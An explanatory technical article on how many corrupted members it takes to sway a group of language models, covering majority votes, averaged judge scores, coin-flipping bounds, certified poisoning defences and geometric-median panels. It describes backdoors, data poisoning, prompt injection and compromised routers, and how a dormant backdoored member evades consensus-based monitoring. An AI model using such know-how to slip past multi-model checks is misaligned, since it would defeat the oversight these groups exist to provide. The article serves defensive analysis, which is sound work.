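# How far a corrupted minority of models can sway a group decision

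## Groups of models and the adversary inside them

Developers often put one question to several AI models and merge the answers into one. Machine-learning researchers call such a group an ensemble, and the practice is much older than today's language models. *Ensembling LLMs for AI-Augmented Cybersecurity Software Requirements Generation* (2026) restates the basic argument for it, that several imperfect predictors together are often more accurate than any one alone. Search engine researchers describe a chorus effect, in which a document that many systems return is more likely to be relevant than one that only a single system returns.

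Some reasons for combining models are specific to language models. *Harnessing Multiple Large Language Models*, a survey by Chen, Lu and colleagues (2025), points out that single models still make errors and invent facts, and that models differ widely in their strengths. Commercial products already combine language models. Microsoft's help page *Use model choice in the Researcher agent* describes a mode called Model Council that runs one question through OpenAI's GPT and Anthropic's Claude, keeps both reports, and adds a summary of where they agree and differ.

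Some researchers also want to use groups of models for safety. *Consensus Sampling for Safer Generative AI* (Kalai, Kalai and Zamir, 2025) argues that it may be more realistic to expect some fraction of independently developed models to be safe than to certify any particular one. *A Byzantine Fault Tolerance Approach towards AI Safety* (deVadoss and Artzt, 2025) proposes running several models side by side in critical systems, so that the majority can override one that is faulty or malicious.

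How much safety this adds depends on what happens when somebody hostile controls part of the group. A *member* is one model, agent or judge whose output enters the group decision, and n is the number of members. The *aggregation rule* is the procedure that turns their outputs into one result.

### Five ways to combine models

The simplest rule is voting, which *Ensemble Learning for Large Language Models in Text and Code Generation* (2025) defines as choosing the members' most common answer. This works well for numbers and multiple-choice options but less well for prose, because, as *Alliance of Stochastic Routing and Reinforcement Fusion for Multi-Model Reasoning* (2026) notes, it is unclear when two differing answers count as the same. One workaround in the survey by Chen and colleagues is to select the response most similar to the others. deVadoss and Artzt suggest having members choose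 from a short list of labels or commands instead. Votes can also be weighted by each model's estimated reliability. A member with a good record then counts for more than one vote, so an adversary who can choose which member to corrupt gains more influence by choosing that one.

A second family of rules averages scores. The members act as judges who score each candidate answer, and the rule returns the candidate with the highest total or average. A hostile judge can give an extreme score, whereas a vote can only add one to a tally.

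A group of models can produce an answer by sampling from their combined probabilities. A language model writes by assigning a probability to every possible next token (a word or piece of a word) and picking from that distribution. A developer can average the distributions of several models at each step, pick one token from the average, and feed it back to all of them. The developer can instead combine the models' probabilities for complete answers, which are found by multiplying the token probabilities. Sampling from a plain average over complete answers is the same as returning the answer of a randomly chosen member, so one corrupted member in five writes a fifth of the answers. Kalai and colleagues instead favour answers to which several models give similar probability. Their method depends on *overlap*, the probability that the honest models jointly place on the same outputs.

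In a fourth arrangement, a final model reads what the others wrote and produces the result. LLM-Blender, an early system of this kind described by Chen and colleagues, ranks the candidate responses and passes the best to a second model, which uses them to write a new answer. Microsoft's Critique is a similar system with two models, in which GPT drafts a report and Claude goes over it. An adversary who controls the final model does not need to corrupt any of the others.

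Members can also exchange answers and revise their own before the group settles on a result. Chen and colleagues classify this as collaboration, which is related to ensembling but distinct from it, because the models often take different roles. The exchange lets a corrupted member try to change what the honest members say, whereas if members answered separately it could only add a bad output of its own.

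Many products that use several models route each query to the one that looks most suitable and give the user that model's answer. No group decision takes place, so the other models offer no protection if the chosen one is corrupted.

### What the adversary can do

Computer scientists defined a strong version of this adversary for groups of servers long before today's language models existed. They call a server *Byzantine* if it may behave in any way. Baker's 2005 slide deck *Practical Byzantine Fault Tolerance*, which draws on the 1982 paper by Lamport, Shostak and Pease, lists what that includes: returning nothing, returning a wrong or deliberately misleading result, and returning different results to different parts of the system.

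In a group of models, a *corrupted member* is likewise one that the adversary fully controls. It may output anything, and f is the number of such members. An *honest member* follows the procedure but can still be wrong. The adversary does not control the aggregation rule; if it did, the members' outputs would be irrelevant.

Much of the server literature uses "faulty" for both accidents and attacks, but the two should be separated. A model that misreads a question may make any error, and another member may well make a different one. A corrupted member returns whichever output does the most harm under the group's decision rule. The difference can be very large. University of Washington lecture slides on a well-known server protocol give its safety target as surviving f failures of any kind, or an unlimited number of crashes. The protocol can therefore deliver a false result if too many servers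 lie, but not because servers go silent. A test in which members make random mistakes is thus a poor guide to how the same group would fare under attack. Honest members can still help the adversary by accident if they have *correlated errors*, meaning that they go wrong on the same cases more often than independent members would.

The result also depends on whether the corrupted members *collude*, meaning that they coordinate their outputs. Two corrupted members' votes add up only if they return the same wrong answer. *Practical Byzantine Fault Tolerance* (Castro and Liskov, 1999), which introduced the protocol in those slides, assumes a strong adversary that coordinates all the faulty servers and can delay messages between the correct ones. The adversary cannot, for example, forge a correct server's signature or delay a correct server forever.

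Adversaries also differ in whether they know the aggregation rule and whether they see the honest outputs before choosing their own. NIST (2025), the US standards institute, similarly sorts attacks on machine learning from white-box (full knowledge of the system) through gray-box to black-box (little or none). It concedes that white-box assumptions are very strong but defends them as a way to test a system against the worst case. For groups of models, the white-box assumption seems more realistic than it sounds. If the honest members are public models, an adversary can put the same question to them and get a fair idea of what they will answer.

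The adversary may want the group to give any wrong answer, one particular answer, or no answer at all. A particular answer is usually the hardest to get, because forcing a specific result takes more control than preventing a correct one. NIST uses the term "integrity violation" for an attack that makes a system produce the attacker's preferred output, and "availability breakdown" for one that cuts users off from the system.

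These two kinds of harm correspond to two established terms in distributed computing. For a group of models, *safety* means that the group never delivers a bad result, and *liveness* means that it eventually delivers some result. *Abstention*, where the group returns no answer, protects safety but sacrifices liveness. When Kalai and colleagues' method relies on only one safe model, the bound on unsafe output still holds, but an adversary can force the group to abstain. Castro and Liskov guarantee both properties for their servers, provided that fewer than a third of them are faulty.

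Safety has a narrower meaning in the server literature, though. deVadoss and Artzt define it as no two non-faulty modules deciding on different outputs, and a group can meet that definition while agreeing on something false. This is mostly not a problem for servers, because Castro and Liskov require them to be deterministic and to start in the same state, so correct servers compute the same result. Two honest language models can give different answers to the same question, and both can be wrong, so a proof that the honest members will agree does not prove that the group's answer is good.

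### How a member becomes corrupted

An adversary can get control of a member at almost any point between its training and the delivery of its answer.

- A *backdoor* is hidden behaviour that stays dormant until a trigger, such as a certain phrase, appears in the input; NIST cites research in which backdoors survived both later fine-tuning and additional safety training.
- With a *poisoned training set* the attacker plants or alters examples in the data from which the model learns, and this takes only a near-constant number of them, according to the title finding of *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (2025).
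- A *hijacked prompt* works on a model that was sound until that moment: the attacker hides instructions in a web page or document that the model will read, and the model may follow them because data and instructions reach it through the same channel.
- A *compromised provider*, the company that hosts the model, can serve a different model from the one the customer pays for or alter the answers on their way back, as *Trusting What You Cannot See* (2026) describes.

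The last route extends to intermediaries. Many applications reach their models through a router, a service that offers several providers behind one address. *The Proxy Knows Too Much* (2026) explains that the router handles every prompt and response in plain text, and that the application cannot tell whether the response it receives is exactly what the provider sent. *Rewriting the Response Path* (2026) cites an incident involving LiteLLM, a relay software package, in which malicious code entered through the package itself.

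Backdoors are a particular problem for groups that monitor their own members. deVadoss and Artzt suggest a supervisor that flags any module that deviates too often from the consensus. But a backdoored member agrees with the others on every ordinary question, so it has a clean record when a question containing its trigger arrives. For this reason, Chu (2026), in *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents*, treats timing as a separate dimension and notes that a dormant payload may go thousands of sessions without firing, or never fire during evaluation.

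The routes also differ in how many members one attack reaches, so a count of corrupted members means little without knowing how many separate break-ins it represents. Kalai and colleagues point out that if a method needs s safe models out of k, an attacker has to plant the same backdoor in more than k − s of them, which is hard when separate companies trained them. But if five models sit behind one router, whoever controls the router controls all five. Castro and Liskov saw the equivalent danger for servers and advised giving each one its own implementation, operating system, root password and administrator.

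### Five members and one wild answer

How far a single corrupted model can move a group's answer can depend heavily on the rule used to combine the individual answers. Suppose five models estimate a quantity. Four return 4, and the fifth, which the adversary controls, returns 1,000. The mean is 1,016 / 5 = 203.2. The median, the middle value once the numbers are in order, is 4.

If the adversary knows that the other four models will return 4, it can set the mean to any target T by having its member return 5T − 16. For a mean of 10, that output is 34, which is much less conspicuous than 1,000. No single output will move the median away from 4.

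More corrupted members change the picture, here with each of them returning 1,000 and every honest member returning 4:

| Corrupted members out of five | Mean | Median |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4 | 4 |
| 1 | 203.2 | 4 |
| 2 | 402.4 | 4 |
| 3 | 601.6 | 1,000 |

The *breakdown point* of a statistic is the smallest share of corrupted inputs that can push it arbitrarily far. One corrupted member is enough to do this to the mean, however large the group, while the median of five members takes three. With three corrupted members, the median is worse than the mean because the adversary sets it outright.

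For any rule that combines models, we need to know the share of corrupted members at which its guarantee ends and how much damage the adversary can do below that share.

The table makes the second question look easier than it is, because its honest members agree perfectly. Suppose instead that the three honest members return 3, 4 and 9, which have a median of 4, and that the other two members are corrupted. If both corrupted members return 1,000, the median of all five becomes 9. If both return 0, it becomes 3. If both return the same number between 3 and 9, that number becomes the median. The median stays within the range of the honest answers, so it has not broken down, but the adversary can move it anywhere in that range. When honest models disagree widely, the range can be wide enough for the adversary to get the result it wants.

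## Counting votes: how many corrupted members flip a majority

Suppose ten members vote on two possible answers and the count is 6 to 4. If the adversary takes over one of the six and switches its vote, the leading answer loses a vote and the other gains one, so the lead of two becomes a 5 to 5 tie.

If the leading answer has a votes and the runner-up has b, switching f votes from the leader to the runner-up makes the count a − f to b + f and shrinks the lead by 2f. The leader stays ahead as long as f is less than (a − b)/2, half its original lead. This also holds with more than two answers, because the adversary needs the fewest switched votes when it moves them from the leader to the runner-up. Making a particular answer win takes at least half the leader's lead over that answer, which is usually more than it takes to stop the leader from winning.

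The margin is often larger than the number of votes that must switch to overturn a decision, because each vote that moves from the winning side to the losing side narrows the margin by two. Kovács, Gunics and colleagues (2025), in *Soft voting robustness in neural network ensembles*, define "voting robustness" as the smallest number of predictions that must change to alter the group's decision, and then equate it with the margin. The two are equal in their example of 6 votes out of 10, where two switches overturn the result, but with a count of 9 to 1 the margin is eight and five switches are enough.

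The halving applies only when the adversary turns members who would have voted for the leader. If it can only silence them or add new members of its own, each one cuts the lead by a single vote, so the adversary needs about twice as many.

If f is exactly (a − b)/2, the vote is tied and the result depends on the tie rule. Shicht and Cassuto (2025), in *Detecting Erroneous Classifiers in Batch Distributed Inference*, toss a coin, which gives the adversary an even chance once it has forced a tie. Levine and Feizi (2020), in *Deep Partition Aggregation*, always pick the answer with the lower index. An adversary who knows this needs one vote fewer when its preferred answer has the lower index. The leader then survives (a − b − 1)/2 switches, compared with (a − b)/2 when ties go its way, both rounded down. If the group instead abstains on a tie, the adversary can block the leading answer with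 one vote fewer than it needs to replace it.

### Honest members who make mistakes

The margin depends on the honest members, who are sometimes wrong. In Condorcet's eighteenth-century jury theorem, which *Probabilistic Aspects of Voting, Intransitivity and Manipulation* (2020) sets out, n voters choose between two answers, and each is right with probability p, independently of the others. If p is above one half, a larger (odd) group is more likely to reach a correct majority, and the probability tends to 1 as the group grows. *Majority Voting and the Condorcet's Jury Theorem* (2020) proves that no other way of combining such votes makes fewer errors if both answers are equally likely beforehand. The theorem fails when votes depend on one another, as *A Law of Large Numbers for Weighted Majority* points out, so calculations that assume independence are optimistic for language models.

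If eleven members are each right 80% of the time and none are corrupted, the majority is right about 98.8% of the time. If f of them are corrupted and there are two possible answers, the corrupted members do best by always voting for the wrong one. The group still needs six correct votes, all from the honest members.

| Corrupted members out of 11 | Correct votes needed from honest members | Group is right |
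|---|---|---|
| 0 | 6 of 11 | 98.8% |
| 1 | 6 of 10 | 96.7% |
| 2 | 6 of 9 | 91.4% |
| 3 | 6 of 8 | 79.7% |
| 4 | 6 of 7 | 57.7% |
| 5 | 6 of 6 | 26.2% |
| 6 | 6 of 5 (impossible) | 0% |

Three corrupted members are enough to make the vote slightly worse than asking one honest member. With five, which is still a minority, the corrupted side wins the vote about three times in four.

Four hostile members bring the group's accuracy down to 57.7%, but four that malfunction do much less harm. If those four answered by coin toss, the group would be right 92.3% of the time. If they returned nothing and the other seven decided by majority, it would be right 96.7% of the time.

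Kovács and colleagues measured the effect of an accidental failure. They built groups of five small neural networks that read handwritten digits, then replaced one network in each group with one trained without three of the ten digits. Accuracy fell by at most 0.16%, although the average margin fell by up to about 12%. The groups averaged their members' probabilities instead of counting votes. More importantly, the replacement network still recognised seven digits and was not designed to make the group fail.

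### The largest share that a majority can withstand

For a large group, the limit follows from a short calculation. There are n − f honest members, and on average p(n − f) of them vote correctly. The correct answer wins if this is more than n/2. Dividing by n gives p(1 − f/n) > 1/2, and therefore

f/n < 1 − 1/(2p).

| Accuracy of honest members (p) | Corrupted share must stay below |
|---|---|
| 60% | 16.7% |
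| 70% | 28.6% |
| 80% | 37.5% |
| 90% | 44.4% |
| 100% | 50% |

The bottom row, where honest members never make a mistake, matches the familiar claim that a majority vote tolerates any corrupted share below half. When honest members are right 60% of the time, the group reaches its limit with one corrupted member in six.

Adding members makes the outcome more certain on either side of the threshold but does not move the threshold itself. If honest members are right 80% of the time and 30 of 101 members are corrupted, the group is right about 96% of the time, and with 300 of 1,001 corrupted it is almost always right. With 40 of 101 corrupted, the group is right about 30% of the time, and with 400 of 1,001 only about 2%. Beyond the threshold, a larger group with the same corrupted share therefore helps the adversary. Making the honest members more accurate raises the threshold.

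The formula is also a special case of the jury theorem for voters of unequal ability. *More, better or different?* (2024) uses the average of the voters' accuracies. A corrupted member has an accuracy of zero, so the average is p(1 − f/n), and the condition is that this stays above one half. *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report* (2026) uses the averaged theorem to explain why combining several backdoor detectors works. It also repeats the claim that the theorem "holds almost surely in almost every situation", even for voters biased towards error. That cannot be true when votes count equally and the corrupted share stays above the threshold.

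In a small group, the chance of a correct majority depends on how accuracy is spread across the members as well as on their average accuracy. Six members who are always right and five corrupted members who are always wrong have an average accuracy of 54.5%, and their majority is always right. Eleven members who are each right 54.5% of the time reach a correct majority only about 62% of the time. *More, better or different?* traces the general result to Hoeffding, who identified the mix of accuracies that gives the best chance of a correct majority for a given average.

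A group can tolerate a larger share of corrupted members when there are many possible answers and the most common one wins. Honest members who are wrong may then split their votes among different answers, while the corrupted members all back the same one. In the extreme case where no two honest members give the same wrong answer, the correct answer only needs more votes than the corrupted members' answer, so p(n − f) must exceed f. That gives f/n < p/(1 + p), which is 44.4% at p = 0.8 and 37.5% at p = 0.6. A sensible adversary would back the wrong answer that honest models give most often, which lowers the limit towards that of the two-answer formula.

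A group can also require more than a bare majority and abstain otherwise. If the same eleven members, four of them corrupted, require seven votes instead of six, wrong results drop from 42.3% to 14.8%, but correct results also drop, from 57.7% to 21.0%, and the group abstains the rest of the time. If they require eight votes, wrong results fall to 3.3%, but correct results become impossible because only seven members are honest. In general, f corrupted members out of n can block every correct answer once the required number of votes exceeds n − f.

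Weighting the votes helps only if the weights are right. *Consensus learning* (2024), which studies ensembles where some learners may be Byzantine, cites a theorem by Nitzan and Paroush that the best rule for independent voters is a weighted majority, with weights that depend only on each voter's accuracy. The standard weight is the logarithm of p/(1 − p), where p is that accuracy. Corrupting a member that is right 95% of the time therefore captures about 2.1 times as much voting weight as corrupting one that is right 80% of the time.

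Shicht and Cassuto try to find the faulty classifier before counting votes. Their simplest detector picks out the classifier that most often disagrees with the majority of the others over a batch of questions. A better-informed version compares each pair's rate of agreement with that pair's normal rate. Both assume a single faulty classifier whose answers flip at random, so they would miss a backdoored member that had behaved normally until then.

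### When honest votes are close to coin flips

At p = 1/2 the threshold is zero, so no fixed share of corrupted members is small enough to be safe. *On the probability of the Condorcet Jury Theorem* (2021) describes the benign version of this, called the "miracle of aggregation". If a fixed share of voters always knows the right answer and everybody else guesses, the majority of a large group is almost certainly right. By the same reasoning, if a corrupted bloc of fixed share always votes for the wrong answer and everybody else guesses, the majority is almost certainly wrong.

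As a group grows, the share of corrupted members needed to sway its vote can shrink. When n honest members vote by coin toss, the number of votes for either side typically differs from n/2 by about √n/2, so around √n corrupted members voting together can usually overcome any chance lead. Ten corrupted members out of 101 get the result they want about 85% of the time. About the same success rate takes 32 members in a group of 1,001 and 100 members, or 1% of the votes, in a group of 10,001.

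Computer scientists measure this power as *influence*. *The Influence of Variables on Boolean Functions*, by Kahn, Kalai and Linial, defines a coalition's influence as the probability that the result is still open after everyone outside the coalition has voted at random. For ten members out of 101, that is about 70.5%. The honest votes have already settled the matter in the coalition's favour in about another 14.7% of cases, which brings the total to the 85%.

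Honest language models do not vote at random, but they may split about evenly on some questions, such as which of two similar essays is better. An adversary who can choose the question would look for one of these. The members' average accuracy over a whole test set is then the wrong figure to use in the threshold formula.

In these examples the adversary picks its members before the vote. *Adaptively Secure Coin-Flipping, Revisited*, by Goldwasser, Tauman Kalai and Park, studies a stronger adversary, who sees every message in a round before deciding which ones to replace. Someone who controls a router between the models and the application is in this position. This adversary can replace votes that went against it, and each such replacement shifts the margin by two, as in the margin rule. With 101 coin-flip votes, replacing five succeeds about 84% of the time, nearly as often as corrupting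 ten members in advance.

### Voting rules that resist larger coalitions

Ben-Or and Linial (1985), in *Collective Coin Flipping, Robust Voting Schemes and Minima of Banzhaf Values*, studied how a group of computers can produce a shared random bit even if some of them cheat. They found voting schemes that resist cheating better than majority voting does.

In a recursive majority, members form groups of three, each group takes a majority vote, and the results are grouped in threes again until one vote remains. *Resilient functions* (Ivanov and Viola, 2024) states that a coalition's influence is at most its size divided by about n^0.63, where n is the number of members. With 729 members, the divisor is 64, so the other members' votes leave the result open to a coalition of 27 at most 42% of the time, compared with about 69% under a simple majority.

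That advantage comes with a serious weakness when honest members are accurate. To control the final vote, an adversary needs two of the three votes that feed into it, then two of the three behind each of those, and so on through all six levels. That takes 64 of the 729 members, under 9% of the group, and an adversary holding those seats decides the result even if every honest member is right. Under a simple majority, it would need 365. A developer could reduce the danger by assigning seats at random after the adversary has committed to which members it will corrupt.

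Kahn and colleagues showed in 1988 that no balanced voting rule can withstand a fixed share of corrupted members, however small, as the group grows. A rule that turns n yes-or-no votes into a yes or a no is balanced if random votes make both results equally likely. For any such rule, some coalition of order n/log n can get whichever result it wants almost every time. Ajtai and Linial came close to this limit in *The influence of large coalitions* (1993), with rules that withstand any coalition of order n/(log n)², and nobody has closed the remaining gap. Their proof showed only that such rules exist. Meka later constructed one that a computer can evaluate efficiently, in *Explicit resilient functions matching Ajtai-Linial* (2015).

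These rules are strange ways to make a decision. In the version that Ivanov and Viola analyse, the members are divided into small blocks in many different ways, and the result is yes only if every division contains at least one block that votes yes unanimously. An adversary with one member in each block of a single division can always force a no. The advantage over a simple majority also appears only in very large groups. Ignoring constant factors, which the theory does not settle, n/(log₂ n)² overtakes √n only at n = 65,536. For a panel of five or fifty language models, this research is mainly a reason not to expect a cleverer counting rule to solve the problem.

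Allowing members to send more than a yes or no does not remove the limit. Chattopadhyay and Gurumukhani (2026), in *A Resolution of Friedgut's Conjecture on Influential Coalitions*, prove that for messages of any length, some coalition of order n/√(log n) can force at least one of the two results, though it may not be able to choose which. Their example is in effect a veto rule, in which each of n members objects with probability 1/n and the group approves only if nobody objects. One corrupted member can always block approval, but ten out of 100 can raise the chance of approval only from 36.6% to 40.5%, because the other 90 must still all agree. A group that used this rule to approve risky actions would have good safety but very poor liveness.

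*Biasing Boolean Functions and Collective Coin-Flipping Protocols over Arbitrary Product Distributions* (2019) extends the limit to independent votes that are not fair coins. A coalition of order n log log n/log n can then force some result. This is consistent with the 37.5% threshold for honest members who are 80% accurate, because the theorem lets the coalition force whichever result is easier, and with accurate honest members that is the correct one.

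With several rounds of messages, a group can withstand a fixed share of corrupted members. The members usually elect a leader, who then tosses the coin. Dodis (2006), in *Fault-Tolerant Leader Election and Collective Coin-Flipping in the Full Information Model*, describes protocols that work for any fixed share below half, and a proof by Saks that none can work at half or above. According to Chattopadhyay, Ringach and colleagues (2025), in *Improved Bounds for Coin Flipping, Leader Election, and Random Selection*, tolerating a fixed share with one-bit messages takes at least about log\* n rounds, where log\* n is the number of times you take the logarithm of n to reach 1. This number is very small (4 for a group of 65,536), so a few rounds may be enough.

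Electing a leader is useless, though, against an adversary that can wait and corrupt the leader after the election, as Goldwasser and colleagues observe. Haitner and Karidi-Heller (2020), in *A Tight Lower Bound on Adaptively Secure Full-Information Coin Flip*, prove that no protocol, however many rounds it takes, withstands more than about √n corruptions by such an adversary. A simple majority vote already withstands that many, up to small factors.

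Dodis also reports that in any of these protocols, if an outcome has probability q when everyone is honest, then for any b, some coalition of b of the n members can raise that probability to at least q^(1 − b/n). If an outcome normally has a 1% chance, some coalition of a tenth of the members can raise it to at least 1.6%, and some coalition of half the members can raise it to at least 10%.

### Separate training data for each member

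So far the adversary has controlled members directly. If it instead poisons their training data, a developer can limit how many members each poisoned example reaches, and then use the vote margin to calculate how many poisoned examples the group can tolerate with a guarantee that its decision won't change.

Levine and Feizi's Deep Partition Aggregation (DPA) was an early method of this kind, built for image classifiers. It uses a hash function, a fixed calculation on the example itself, to assign each training example to one of k partitions. It then trains a separate classifier on each partition and takes their most common answer. Because the hash depends only on the example, an attacker who inserts or deletes one example changes one partition and therefore at most one vote.

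The guarantee follows from the margin rule. If 1,200 classifiers vote 1,000 to 100 for a label over its closest rival, at least 450 votes must switch to dislodge it, so no set of 449 insertions and deletions can change the answer. Levine and Feizi call this number a *certificate* and compute one for each input. Altering an existing example counts as a deletion plus an insertion, because the altered version may land in a different partition. If the training set is already poisoned, but by no more changes than the certificate allows, the answer is the same as clean data would have produced, though it can still be wrong.

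Levine and Feizi tested DPA on handwritten digits (MNIST), small photographs in ten categories (CIFAR-10) and German traffic signs (GTSRB). The table's last column lists the number of insertions or deletions at which half of the test images are still both correctly classified and certified.

| Data set | Partitions | One classifier's accuracy | Vote's accuracy | Certified changes (median) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
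| MNIST | 1,200 | 77.0% | 95.9% | 448 |
| MNIST | 3,000 | 49.5% | 93.4% | 509 |
| CIFAR-10 | 50 | 56.4% | 70.2% | 9 |
| CIFAR-10 | 250 | 35.2% | 55.7% | 5 |
| CIFAR-10 | 1,000 | 23.2% | 44.5% | none |
| GTSRB | 50 | 73.9% | 89.2% | 20 |
| GTSRB | 100 | 35.6% | 55.9% | 4 |

On the digits, classifiers that are right less than half the time reach 93.4% accuracy when they vote, because their wrong answers scatter. No certificate can exceed k/2, so a developer who wants strong guarantees needs many partitions, but each classifier then learns from less data. On the CIFAR-10 photographs, going from 50 partitions to 250 weakens the classifiers so much that the median certificate shrinks from nine changes to five. Even nine is very few in a training set of 50,000 images.

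The guarantee is much stronger if the attacker can change only labels. For this case, Levine and Feizi let every classifier learn general visual features from all the images, without labels, and use only its own partition's labels. With 1,000 partitions on CIFAR-10, a single classifier's accuracy rises from 23.2% to 75.8%, the vote's accuracy reaches 89.0%, and the median certificate covers 392 changed labels. The guarantee holds only if the attacker hasn't altered the images, since all the classifiers learn from them.

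DPA certificates pessimistically assume that a single poisoned example can change a classifier's vote. If an attack needs a hundred examples to change one vote, the attacker must place a hundred in the partition of each classifier they target. According to *On Practical Aspects of Aggregation Defenses against Data Poisoning Attacks* (2023), the certificates also cover backdoors, as long as the attacker cannot make the trigger work without poisoning the training data.

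Later methods divide the data differently. Bagging trains each classifier on a random sample of the data and gives guarantees that hold with high probability, while DPA's are certain. Finite Aggregation, from *Improved Certified Defenses against Data Poisoning with (Deterministic) Finite Aggregation* (2022), splits the data into kd small partitions and copies each into d of kd larger, overlapping training sets. Each classifier trains on as much data as in DPA, but there are d times as many classifiers to train. One poisoned example can reach up to d classifiers, which is the same share of the votes as in DPA. The advantage is that the attacker can't choose those d classifiers individually. Some may already be voting against the leader, and the attacker gains nothing by corrupting them.

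Rearranging the training data may not make certificates much larger. *Lethal Dose Conjecture on Data Poisoning* (2022) proposes that if a task takes at least m clean examples to learn, no method trained on N examples can withstand more than about N/m poisoned ones. DPA with N/m partitions comes within a constant factor of this limit, provided its classifiers learn from as few examples as possible. If the conjecture is right, larger certificates will have to come mostly from more training data or from models that need less of it.

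Developers cannot get such a certificate by having existing language models vote. The certificate depends on knowing that each training example reached only one member, or a known few, and models from different companies may well have learned from many of the same web pages.

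## Averaging scores: panels of language-model judges

Votes are hard to count when the answers are prose. To evaluate a summary or a medical reply, developers often have several language-model judges each score it, for example from 0 to 4, and average the scores.

In *Replacing Judges with Juries*, Verga, Hofstätter and colleagues (2024) introduced an early panel of language-model judges, the Panel of LLM Evaluators (PoLL). They replaced GPT-4, then the usual judge, with three smaller models from different companies: Command R, Claude 3 Haiku and GPT-3.5. They took a majority vote when the verdict was either correct or incorrect, but averaged scores from 1 to 5 because three judges often produced no clear majority.

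The panel agreed with human graders more than GPT-4 did. On one set of factual questions, the panel scored 0.763 and GPT-4 scored 0.627, on a scale where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement. Part of that lead came from the prompt, since telling GPT-4 not to overthink raised its score to 0.725. The panel was also seven to eight times cheaper. On one data set, each judge scored its own answers more generously than any other judge did. Averaging dilutes this mild, unintended bias, but an adversary can introduce a much larger one.

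### What one extreme score can do

On a scale from 0 to K, a corrupted judge can change its own score by at most K, so f corrupted judges can move the mean of n scores by at most fK/n. In a panel of three scoring from 0 to 4, one corrupted judge can move the mean by up to 1.33 points. The full shift is possible only if that judge's honest score would have been at one end of the scale.

Comparisons are easier to corrupt than single scores, because a corrupted judge can lower one candidate and raise the other. Suppose the honest judges prefer answer A to answer B by g points on average, on a scale that spans K points. If f of the n judges are corrupted and give A the minimum and B the maximum, B wins when fK is greater than (n − f)g, which means the corrupted share of the panel must exceed g/(g + K). On a 0–4 scale, one corrupted judge in nine can cancel a lead of half a point, and one in five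 can cancel a lead of a full point. In a panel of three, a single corrupted judge can overturn any lead below two points. If the judges had instead voted for the better answer, and every honest judge had preferred A, the adversary would have needed half the panel.

Developers still use the mean. *Evaluating Multimodal LLMs for Inpatient Diagnosis* (2026) averaged the scores that three judges (Gemini 2.5 Pro, o3 and Claude Opus 4.1) gave to the diagnoses of ten models. It found no clear advantage in the median because the judges agreed so closely. That is a sound reason to use the mean if all the judges are honest, but if one might be corrupted, close agreement is a reason to use the median. The median would then barely differ from the mean when the judges are honest, and a corrupted judge could move it very little.

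### Is the damage to a mean really unlimited?

Acharya, Pan and Verkhovsky (2026), in *ROPOLL*, analyse judge panels with a model that the statistician Peter Huber introduced in 1964. In Huber's contamination model, each score comes from the distribution

(1 − e)P + eQ,

where P is the distribution of honest scores, Q is any distribution at all, and e is the corrupted share. Acharya and colleagues assume that honest scores are right on average, and let e differ between judges.

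This adversary differs slightly from one that controls f judges. It corrupts each judge at random on each question, so a panel of three with e = 30% will sometimes have no corrupted scores and sometimes three. Huber's best-known result was about keeping an estimate's variance low. *Robust Covariance Estimation for Approximate Factor Models* (2016) points out that, for estimating the centre of the honest scores, Huber's contamination model makes sense only if the contamination is symmetric. Hostile judges would all push scores in the same direction, so bias is a bigger concern here than variance.

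A single corrupted judge can bias a panel's mean score by any amount. Suppose judge i is corrupted with probability eᵢ, and its corrupted scores average sᵢ points above the true score. The bias of the panel's mean is then the average of eᵢsᵢ over all n judges. To produce a bias of B with one judge, the adversary sets that judge's s to nB/e. With five judges, one of them corrupted 30% of the time, a bias of 2 points requires corrupted scores 33.3 points too high. Adding honest judges does not help, because the adversary can increase s to match.

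On a 0–4 scale, however, no judge can be 33.3 points too high. If the software that reads the scores rejects or clips anything outside the scale, the same judge can bias the panel by at most 0.3 × 4/5 = 0.24 points on average. Adding honest judges then helps, because one judge's influence on a panel of n judges shrinks as 1/n. Acharya and colleagues assume bounded scores elsewhere in the paper. Their result is correct for a panel that accepts any number, so it is mostly an argument for checking the range of scores before averaging them.

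Even with clipping, corrupted judges can bias the mean score by up to eK, and enlarging the panel does not lower this limit if the corrupted share stays the same.

### The geometric median

Acharya and colleagues propose RoPoLL, which keeps the panel but replaces the mean with the *geometric median*. Judges often score several attributes at once, such as helpfulness and correctness, so each judge's output is a point in a space with one dimension per attribute. The geometric median is the point z that minimises the total distance to all the judges' points:

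‖z − y₁‖ + ‖z − y₂‖ + … + ‖z − yₙ‖.

With a single attribute this is the ordinary median.

We can picture each judge pulling on z with a string, with z settling where the pulls cancel. For the mean, a judge pulls harder the farther it is from z. For the geometric median, every judge pulls with the same strength at any distance, which explains the breakdown point. If z were very far from the honest judges, they would all pull it back in nearly the same direction with a combined strength of n − f, and the corrupted judges could resist with a strength of at most f. The corrupted judges can therefore keep z that far away only if they make up at least half of the panel.

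A panel of three tolerates one corrupted judge. A panel of four also tolerates only one, because two corrupted judges would make up half the panel. A panel of five tolerates two.

The geometric median has no simple formula, but a procedure by Weiszfeld from 1937 finds it quickly:

1. Start at the mean.
2. Give each judge a weight of one divided by its distance from the current point. (A small minimum distance prevents division by zero.)
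3. Move to the weighted average, and repeat until the point barely moves.

This takes microseconds for a typical panel, while each judge takes seconds to produce its scores.

### Other robust averages

The *coordinate-wise median* takes the median of each attribute separately. Acharya and colleagues argue that it misses scores that look plausible on each attribute but are strange in combination, such as a corrupted judge's (0, 5) when the true scores are (2.5, 2.5) on a 0–5 scale. This example does not show a failure, because if the honest judges cluster around (2.5, 2.5), the coordinate-wise median stays in that cluster.

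The coordinate-wise median can go wrong when honest judges disagree. If three judges score a reply on three attributes as (4, 0, 0), (0, 4, 0) and (0, 0, 4), the coordinate-wise median is (0, 0, 0), although every judge gave the reply full marks on one attribute. The geometric median is about 1.33 on each attribute.

But the geometric median has a weakness that the coordinate-wise median lacks, which is that disagreement about one attribute lets an adversary change another. Suppose two honest judges agree about a reply's accuracy and disagree completely about its clarity:

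| | Accuracy | Clarity |
|---|---|---|
| Honest judge 1 | 2 | 0 |
| Honest judge 2 | 2 | 4 |
| Corrupted judge | 4 | 2 |
| Mean | 2.67 | 2 |
| Coordinate-wise median | 2 | 2 |
| Geometric median | 3.15 | 2 |

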